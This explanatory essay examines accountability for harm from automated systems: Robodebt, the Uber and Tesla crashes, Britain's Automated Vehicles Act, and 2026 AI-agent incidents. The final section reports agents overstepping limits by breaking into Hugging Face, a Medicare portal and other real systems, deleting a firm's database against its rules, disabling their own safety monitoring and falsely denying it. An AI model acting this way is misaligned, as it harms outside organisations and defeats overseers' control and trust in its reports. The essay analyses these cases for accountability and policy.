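Tudge, the minister, commissioned a second outside review of the scheme from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), but it never reached him. The New Daily (2023) reported that PwC did not deliver a final report because Human Services had told it that a presentation midway through the work was enough. The Royal Commission found that the report was nearly complete and that the department paid the rest of the fee without receiving the report. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, had told PwC not to hand it over, to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the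 Ombudsman.

The NACC did not reach the same conclusion about Campbell, whom it cleared of corrupt conduct. It ordered PwC to hand over any record of such an instruction, but none of the eight documents PwC produced recorded one. Whether or not there was an instruction, the missing report protected the department twice, first because the minister could not read it and later because nobody could show why it was missing.

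Recipients who appealed to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to many rulings in which the tribunal's lower tier rejected the use of averaging. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish lower-tier decisions. The department did not appeal the rulings it lost, and it left the scheme unchanged. If it had appealed, the upper tier would have published a decision that other recipients could cite.

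Human Services treated its first test case in the Federal Court in a similar way. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019 to establish that debts based on averaging were unlawful. The department recalculated her debt, reduced it to zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. A few months later a second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued over a debt of about A$2,700, which the department then recalculated as A$1.48. But the department had already taken her tax refund, and she claimed interest on the money, so the court still had a dispute to decide.

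The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The lawyer at Social Services had raised the same doubt nearly five years earlier. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared Amato's debt unlawful. By conceding, the government avoided a trial at which its witnesses would have had to explain what they knew and when.

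### What the scheme cost, and whom

The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them. One was Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

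In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme, as Australia's banking regulator recounts (APRA, 2024). That November the government settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds, without admitting liability. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

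Lawyers for the recipients went back to court with evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation. The difference shows how much an organisation can save by settling before anyone has seen its documents. But taxpayers, rather than the officials responsible, paid for both settlements.

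The officials faced mostly professional sanctions. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commissioner, who oversees the conduct of federal officials, announced that 12 current and former public servants had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times in total. Campbell accounted for 12 of those breaches, but she had already resigned. Those who still worked for the government faced penalties short of dismissal. Officials could therefore avoid punishment by leaving in time. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) had recommended closing this gap by allowing formal disciplinary declarations against former officials and heads of agencies.

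### How the inquiries obtained the facts

The Ombudsman had asked departments for documents and largely accepted their explanation. The Royal Commission issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. The commission also questioned 115 witnesses in public. It could then compare what officials had told the Ombudsman with their emails to each other at the time, including the instructions behind the 2014 legal advice. Those instructions showed that the advice had concerned essentially the same scheme.

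The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023: Morrison, Campbell, Withnell, Wilson and two other senior officials. In June 2024 the NACC announced that it would not investigate, saying that an investigation was unlikely to "obtain significant new evidence" (The New Daily, 2024). After hundreds of people complained, the NACC's independent inspector found that the head of the NACC had mismanaged a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the decision and reversed it in February 2025.

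The prediction about evidence was partly wrong. Most of the documents the two departments gave the NACC duplicated material it could already see. The new evidence came from questioning 39 witnesses in private hearings. Withnell said there that he had rewritten the proposal to make it look as though averaging had been removed, and that he had always known it was still part of the plan. Wilson conceded that she had probably left the 2014 legal advice out of the reply to the Ombudsman.

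In March 2026 the NACC found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that anti-corruption bodies can force witnesses to answer even when the answers incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them. The NACC thought prosecutors could have used what the two had told the Royal Commission, but that this evidence would have left a jury with reasonable doubt without the later admissions.

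This protection therefore prevented punishment, but without it Withnell and Wilson might have refused to answer, and the public would probably not know what they had done. An inquiry can lead to both the truth and a conviction only if documents or other witnesses prove the same facts. This gives officials a strong reason to avoid writing down awkward decisions, and the Royal Commission recommended new standards for recording important decisions and discussions.

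Neither inquiry led to any formal penalty for a minister. The Royal Commission said the evidence raised the question of whether Morrison knew Cabinet was being misled, or dishonestly avoided making an obvious inquiry, but it did not decide. The NACC cleared him and, according to Canberra Daily, attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026) welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*. Monash Lens concludes that a minister can escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised". A rule that punishes only deliberate deception gives ministers a reason not to ask questions, because they can avoid blame if officials mislead them.

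### Reform of automated decisions

The Royal Commission made two recommendations about automated decisions. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, under which people would have a clear way to challenge decisions, departments would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but accepting these two committed it only to considering the changes.

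The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation on the framework from late 2024. When the NACC reported in March 2026, Monash Lens still listed automated decision-making among the areas needing reform. A narrower change, an amendment to the Privacy Act, has become law. From 10 December 2026, it requires organisations, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer using personal information. It doesn't give outside experts access to the algorithms or create an auditor.

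Such a notice would have done little to stop Robodebt. Recipients soon worked out that a computer was averaging their income, but they couldn't see the legal advice against it. Other recommendations addressed hidden legal advice more directly. One would require proposals for new policies to state whether they need a change in the law, and another would require departments to attach any legal advice on that question to the proposals they send to ministers. A third would legally require departments to help the Ombudsman with investigations.

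The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on departments' dealings with the Ombudsman, and considers them sufficient to prevent the same kind of corruption. These may well be the most useful reforms to come out of the affair, although none is specific to computers. A minister who receives the legal advice with the proposal can no longer claim that nobody passed it on. But the rules still depend on officials asking for honest advice, and they give welfare recipients no new way to find out what the advice was.

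## Driver assistance and self-driving cars

Driver assistance systems steer a car and control its speed while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. Self-driving systems are meant to work without that person, though companies usually test them with someone on board. In both cases, the person whose job is to catch the system's mistakes is the obvious one to blame when one goes uncorrected.

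After a fatal crash in Arizona, the only person convicted was a company's test driver. After another fatal crash thirteen months later, in Florida, a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay about $243 million. Since these crashes, Britain has passed a law that decides in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee in the driver's seat, had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

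The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something else, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never identified that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although it trained its operators to look out for them.

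The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to let the operator take over. By the end of that second, the car could not stop in time, and Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking if it would only make a collision less severe.

Volvo's emergency braking system might have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, and the system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched the system off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber changed its radar's frequency and left Volvo's system on.

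Safety therefore depended on Vasquez, the car's operator. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a reward for her performance. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

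The NTSB pointed to decades of research showing that people are very bad at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber should therefore have expected some of its operators to stop paying attention. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the year before the crash.

Even so, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. That order is defensible. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, though her lawyers later said she was looking at work messages on another phone. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four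 seconds. The better argument for Vasquez concerns the hours of monitoring that preceded the crash. She only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death. But Uber controlled almost everything that made her inattention likely or made it fatal.

### Why only the operator faced charges

The county prosecutor in Phoenix passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest, having previously worked with Uber on what Jones Day (2019) describes as a public safety campaign. Polk (2019), the prosecutor there, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She sent the letter eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety management.

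Polk's decision also removed the conflict of interest, so she returned the case to the first office to consider other charges. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer asked the judge to recognise Uber's share of the blame, since it had sent her out without a second employee, and that the prosecutor answered that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

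That answer shows how the agency strategy worked, whether or not anyone at Uber intended it. Uber had made one person, Vasquez, formally responsible for watching the road, so the prosecutor only had to cite her duties, and Uber did not have to accuse her of anything.

No civil court examined Uber's conduct either, because the company soon settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). If the family had gone to trial, federal law would have stopped them from using the NTSB's report as evidence. The rule keeps safety investigations separate from disputes over money, which presumably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also prevents the jury from seeing the fullest account of a company's failings.

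Uber did face some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its tests, and Uber kept its cars off public roads everywhere for nine months. When it resumed, it had a separate safety department, two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. The investigation and the suspension probably did more for safety than the prosecution of Vasquez, who had no say over any of these measures.

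### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

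Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers.

Tesla replied that McGee was entirely to blame, because both the law and the owner's manual made the driver responsible whether or not Autopilot was on. This defence had worked for years. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that Tesla had won two earlier cases over alleged design flaws in court and settled at least four others before trial. A manual that leaves the driver in charge at all times is a policy strategy, because it gives the company a good defence after any accident without requiring it to find out whether drivers follow the manual.

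The defence was harder to reconcile with how Tesla marketed the car. The claimants' lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Jurors also heard public claims about the system by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Tesla later argued that this evidence was unfair, but the judge, Beth Bloom, disagreed (Electrek, 2026). Bloom had dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation before the trial (Fortune, 2025), so the marketing mattered only as evidence about the design, the warnings and Tesla's attitude to risk.

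### The missing crash data

Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a file recording what its cameras had detected, and marked its own copy for deletion. The claimants spent years asking for the file, and Tesla said it didn't have it.

Thadani and Siddiqui report that about two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held one copy of the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the other copy, which was on Tesla's central database.

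In 2024 the claimants' lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, but the hacker refused because this could have destroyed the file. He worked from a copy and within minutes found the snapshot, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that it had the data on its own servers after all.

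The recovered data showed that the car had detected the SUV from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in a little under two seconds. The claimants said the data proved that the car detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla said the data proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, so the company would have had no reason to hide it. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay what the claimants had spent recovering it.

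Crash data can also clear a manufacturer. In a later case in Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a woman inside. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A company that holds the only usable copy of the data can produce it in cases like this one and fail to find it in others. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not repeat the recovery on a new car.

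### How the award adds up

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It valued the claimants' total losses at $129 million, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal.

| Part of the award | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for all losses | | $129.00 million |
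| McGee's share | 67% of $129 million | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | $200.00 million |
| Total that Tesla must pay | $42.57 million + $200 million | $242.57 million |

Tesla's share of the compensation is $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Punitive damages make up the rest of the $243 million award, more than four-fifths of it, and are most of what Tesla could save by appealing. Under the rule the court applied, the claimants bear the loss if the driver, McGee, can't pay his share of the compensation, whereas joint and several liability would have let them collect it from Tesla.

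Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom multiplied the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber says she should have multiplied only Tesla's share. The limit would then be $127.71 million, and Tesla would owe $170.28 million in all. The Chamber also argues that the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to the same amount as Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $85.14 million.

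Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Chamber's case page lists the appeal as pending, so the verdict may still be changed or overturned.

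The Chamber mainly objects to Tesla being held liable at all. It points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that the features the claimants wanted were not standard in the industry in 2019. It also argues that Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance, so the verdict is an "innovation tax" on life-saving features. In 2025 a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages against Tesla on similar facts, partly because the car met industry standards and came with repeated warnings.

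This is a serious argument about punitive damages, where the claimants must prove something close to recklessness. It is weaker as a defence of the design. The NTSB's research on attention implies that driver assistance changes how people drive as well as adding a safety feature, because drivers watch the road less when the car seems to be driving well. It is reasonable to ask a manufacturer that causes this change to do something about it. Following industry practice is also a poor defence when the whole industry is new and every firm has the same reason to leave the driver responsible.

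### What changed the outcome

Both drivers were distracted, and the NTSB in one case and the jury in the other held the driver mainly responsible. But a criminal court can't assign a company one-third of the guilt. Once the Arizona prosecutor decided she couldn't prove beyond reasonable doubt that Uber had committed a crime, nobody could make Uber answer for its part. The Florida jurors could blame McGee for most of the crash and still make Tesla pay for the rest. The claimants didn't need a prosecutor's permission to sue, though they had to turn down a confidential settlement offer of what they called "a lot of money".

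The NTSB obtained Uber's records, including details of its software and staffing, but could not punish anyone. The Florida court could punish Tesla, but it nearly decided the case without the most important file. Finding the file seems to have hurt Tesla more than its contents did. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the file probably had a "significant impact on the verdict".

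Marketing mattered only in the Florida case, because Tesla had sold McGee a product and given him an idea of what it could do, whereas Uber had trained Vasquez as an employee and told her to watch the road. Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so nobody can say how much the product's name, the missing data and the design each contributed to this one. A single verdict also doesn't show that the old defence has stopped working.

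### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

British law is now meant to settle these questions before a crash. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it passes a test of whether it can drive itself safely and legally. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the test is based on the standard that authorised cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

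Each authorisation must name one "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the carmaker or the software company. SCL's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* says this entity is ultimately responsible for ensuring that the car keeps passing the test. Taylor Wessing notes that the government can suspend, change or withdraw the authorisation if the car breaks a traffic law or stops meeting its conditions.

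The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge" while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge commits no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or drives dangerously. The immunity covers the way the car drives and little else, so the user-in-charge still has a driver's other duties, such as having insurance.

The self-driving entity commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the government or gives false information, and a more serious one if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Ministers can reserve certain marketing terms for authorised cars, and the Act bans marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself.

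| Provision | Strategy it blocks | What it would have met in the American cases |
|---|---|---|
| One named self-driving entity | Agency strategy: carmaker, software firm and user each point to another | Uber's reliance on its operator |
| Immunity for the user-in-charge | Agency strategy: leaving formal responsibility with the person in the seat | The "one job" argument |
| Safety standard based on good human drivers | Policy strategy: doing what the rest of the industry does | The argument that nobody offered better features in 2019 |
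| Offences for false or withheld information | Presentational strategy: denial and selective disclosure | The missing collision snapshot |
| Limits on marketing | Presentational strategy: selling a car as automatic and defending it as manual | The name "Autopilot" |

Victims have a separate route to compensation under a 2018 law. When a self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, as Shoosmiths explains. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove which company made the mistake.

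### What is in force, and the objections

Very little of this has been tried. The Act's permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses opened in May 2026, but nobody had used it by September (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). London's first robotaxis, which the British company Wayve runs with Uber, operate under ordinary minicab licences that require a human driver. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee was still considering what criteria driverless services should meet before they receive consent (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

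The immunity depends on the main authorisation scheme, which isn't ready. The government's Statement of Safety Principles, which will guide authorisation decisions, was still a draft in September 2026. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, an industry body, supports the draft, so at least part of the industry does not think this kind of regulation holds back innovation. Browne Jacobson points out that much else, including the rules on misleading marketing, depends on further regulations. No court has yet had to decide the limits of the immunity.

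The immunity's most important limit is that it applies only to authorised self-driving cars. Uber's test car would not have qualified because it was still in development, and McGee's Tesla would not have qualified because Autopilot needed a driver to watch the road. People now riding in London's robotaxis don't have the immunity either. For driver assistance, which is what most people can buy, the Act leaves the driver responsible and only restricts what the manufacturer may call the product. A firm might prefer to sell a very capable system as driver assistance rather than seek authorisation, because its customers would then remain liable for the system's mistakes.

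Handover is another weak point. An authorised car may prompt the user-in-charge to take over, and the user loses immunity if they haven't done so when the allowed time runs out. Whether this recreates the Tempe problem depends on how long the user has and what the car does if nobody responds. The user could be blamed for far more if the car gave two seconds' warning and then kept driving than if it gave ten seconds' warning and then stopped safely.

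Naming one entity could also encourage large firms to have a smaller partner named instead. The Act guards against this by requiring the entity to be competent and in good financial standing. Cars without a user-in-charge also have a licensed operator with its own duties, so two companies could still dispute whether bad software or bad supervision caused a crash.

The information offences may be hard to enforce. A regulator has to learn that a file exists before it can punish a company for withholding it, and if the company says it was "clumsy", prosecutors would find that difficult to disprove. In Florida, the claimants learned what information Tesla had only because the police had kept a damaged computer for five years. The British offences also concern information owed to the government, and they don't entitle an injured person to see the file. The European Union's new product liability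 rules address this problem through disclosure in court.

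## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

When AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, the companies running them could not blame a person in the driver's seat, as Uber and Tesla could. An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task in many steps, visiting websites and running commands without asking a person to approve each one. Press reports often said these agents had "gone rogue". If people accept that as an explanation, the company that built the agent and set it to work may escape blame.

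### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The test measured the models' hacking ability, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for it. According to Paubox, OpenAI said the models had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of information about the test.

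Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with its testing partner meant they did have access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that one model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and that another published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems.

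Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. The search missed a batch, SecurityWeek reports, and Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, only while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and was investigating the incidents. In October Anthropic told the US government that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The State Department processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

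Both companies ran these tests without the usual safeguards to measure what the underlying models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in the July cases. That didn't help the organisations the models broke into, though it may reassure Anthropic's customers. A company that removes the safeguards has more reason to check that the test environment is closed.

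### The Medicare portal

In the best-documented case, OpenAI asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agent reached four government systems.

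In November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened in Canberra from these messages. The table combines that account with what OpenAI and ministers said in September.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Who had now learned of it |
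|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | Nobody, as far as the records show |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old test and training runs | OpenAI |
| Early September | Deputy prime minister Richard Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who by Marles's account does not mention it | |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | |
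| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia staff find the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | Staff start checking the claim and securing the system | The agency's technology executives |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and notify the Australian Signals Directorate | The national cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | Word reaches the centre of government, nine days after the email | The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
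| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details, and OpenAI briefs officials | |
| 24 September | Prime minister Anthony Albanese speaks to Altman and announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. For about the first 55, its security team hadn't recorded the incident because the company had failed to look. OpenAI then chose to wait another 29 days. It says it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email it eventually sent had only five paragraphs, though it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The security team had recorded the incident by the time Marles met Altman, but that doesn't show that Altman knew about it.

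The wording of the message and where it was sent also mattered. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" and emailed the address any member of the public would use. Outsiders normally report weaknesses this way, but OpenAI was also reporting a break-in by its own software, and a company of its size could have telephoned a minister.

Officials in Canberra then added to the delay by taking almost 36 hours to open the email and twelve days to ask OpenAI for the details it had offered in its first message. Some of this delay was reasonable, because staff had to check that the claim was genuine and a weekend intervened. They had also begun securing the system by 14 September. The signals directorate knew four days before the prime minister's office did, which is harder to explain. The messages show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to, so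 both sides were thinking about the timing of the news.

Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long". This was fair, but it drew attention to OpenAI's part of the delay rather than the government's. To his credit, he also announced that an inquiry would examine why Australian security agencies had failed to detect the breach and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The Guardian soon reported much of the Canberra delay as well, according to Bot Mutiny, and documents released in November confirmed that the prime minister's office had heard only after nine days.

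Both sides accept most of the facts, including that the agent reached material that was not public, that nobody had asked it to break in, and that there is no evidence it saw patients' records. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since published it.

Albanese and OpenAI appeared to disagree about whether the agent had changed anything. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server, and that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. But OpenAI had disclosed more in private, telling Services Australia in an email two weeks earlier that the model could "create and read back a small test file on the server". The forensic investigation was to determine whether the agent wrote anything more.

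### "Rogue", "unintended", "sandbox"

The companies' statements contain examples of most of Hood's presentational strategies, but the best-known word for the incidents, "rogue", comes mainly from other people. Journalists used it all summer, including in the headline of SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*. The word is an excellent excuse for a company, which can use it to concede the harm while blaming the software. One Australian expert quoted by Scimex objected that "the real story is economics, geopolitics and governance".

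Nolan (2026) wrote that Claude models "broke out" of their test environment, while Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". Anthropic's wording is less dramatic and more useful, because engineers can fix a misconfiguration. But it also places the fault with Anthropic's evaluation partner, even though Anthropic chose the partner, wrote the instructions and removed the safeguards. This is the same agency strategy that a hospital uses when it blames its cleaning contractor. Axios's account of a misunderstanding between the two organisations divides the fault more evenly.

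OpenAI said of the Australian incidents that "our models took actions we did not intend". Marles treated the lack of intent as grounds for criticism, saying that the agent had climbed a fence and "the point is it was unintended". He was more alarmed by a company that can't predict what its software will do than by one that gives it bad orders. Lack of intent is also a weak defence to a negligence claim, because negligence doesn't require intent to cause harm. It helps more against a criminal charge, since American hacking law generally requires intent.

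A "sandbox" is a closed environment for running software safely. The National (2026) quotes the phrase "sandboxed testing environment" in its report on the Hugging Face break-in. The phrase describes the environment's purpose, but a reader may assume the environment was actually closed. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions described a sandbox, but the models had an open internet connection the whole time. Brinsa points out that a regulator can check whether words like "sandboxed" and "isolated" are true when a company uses them to sell to customers.

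*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. In October, OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence. The phrase makes breaking the rules sound like excessive diligence, which is close to what Hood calls justification. But OpenAI also said it had no satisfying explanation, which a company concerned only with its image would probably have left out.

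The clearest attempts at denial and delay concern a German wiki that a group of OpenAI's agents had targeted. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them, but the allegation was about executives. It also argued, correctly, that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, but it could have told the people who ran the wiki without one. Later in September, the company announced its own disclosure framework.

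### Ferguson's objection

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool carries out an instruction, people look to whoever gave the instruction and don't treat the tool as the problem. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports his claim that when companies had said a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails (logs of the instructions, permissions and actions behind an event) later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) quotes him as saying that "audit trails tell the real story".

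This fits Anthropic's July cases fairly well, because the models were carrying out a hacking exercise Anthropic had set them, though the targets turned out to be real. It fits the Medicare case badly, because OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending and the agent broke in after a system denied it data. An audit trail there would show that the instruction was innocent and that the agent departed from it.

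Some agents have also broken explicit rules. In April, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took about nine seconds to delete the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and the agent afterwards listed the ones it had violated. Brinsa argues that the agent never exceeded the access it had. The rules forbade the deletion, but nothing in the system prevented it or required a person to confirm it.

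The PocketOS case undermines Ferguson's factual claim more than his conclusion. A company can be responsible for what its agent was able to do even if it never asked the agent to do it. OpenAI can also be responsible for behaviour it can't explain, since not knowing why its agents weakened their monitoring gives it more reason to limit what they can access. A company has a better defence if it could not have foreseen the harm. In June OpenAI might have argued that nobody expected a research agent to break into a government portal, but after the July disclosures no developer could argue this convincingly.

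The companies' voluntary disclosures are also evidence against the view that they were simply evading blame. The public knows about most of these incidents because the companies looked for them and published what they found. Two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's tests had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Australia had not detected the Medicare breach. Without the companies' disclosures, several cases would probably never have become public. Still, a company that discloses voluntarily chooses when to look, what to describe and how to word it. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI's announcement, and by then its earliest case was six months old.

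Ferguson's position is narrower than the speech suggests. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a developer isn't liable merely because customers could misuse its product, and the agency later cancelled the order under his leadership. He also told the Austin audience that it was too early for new laws. No rule or court decision supports his remarks, as Brinsa notes, so Zweifel-Keegan goes too far in saying they create a "de facto federal standard" under which companies must log who authorised each task, and with what permissions and limits. But a cautious company lawyer might well recommend such logs anyway.

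The company under suspicion also usually holds the only copy of the logs, as in the Tesla case. The logs can show what happened only if the company keeps them and someone outside it can read them.

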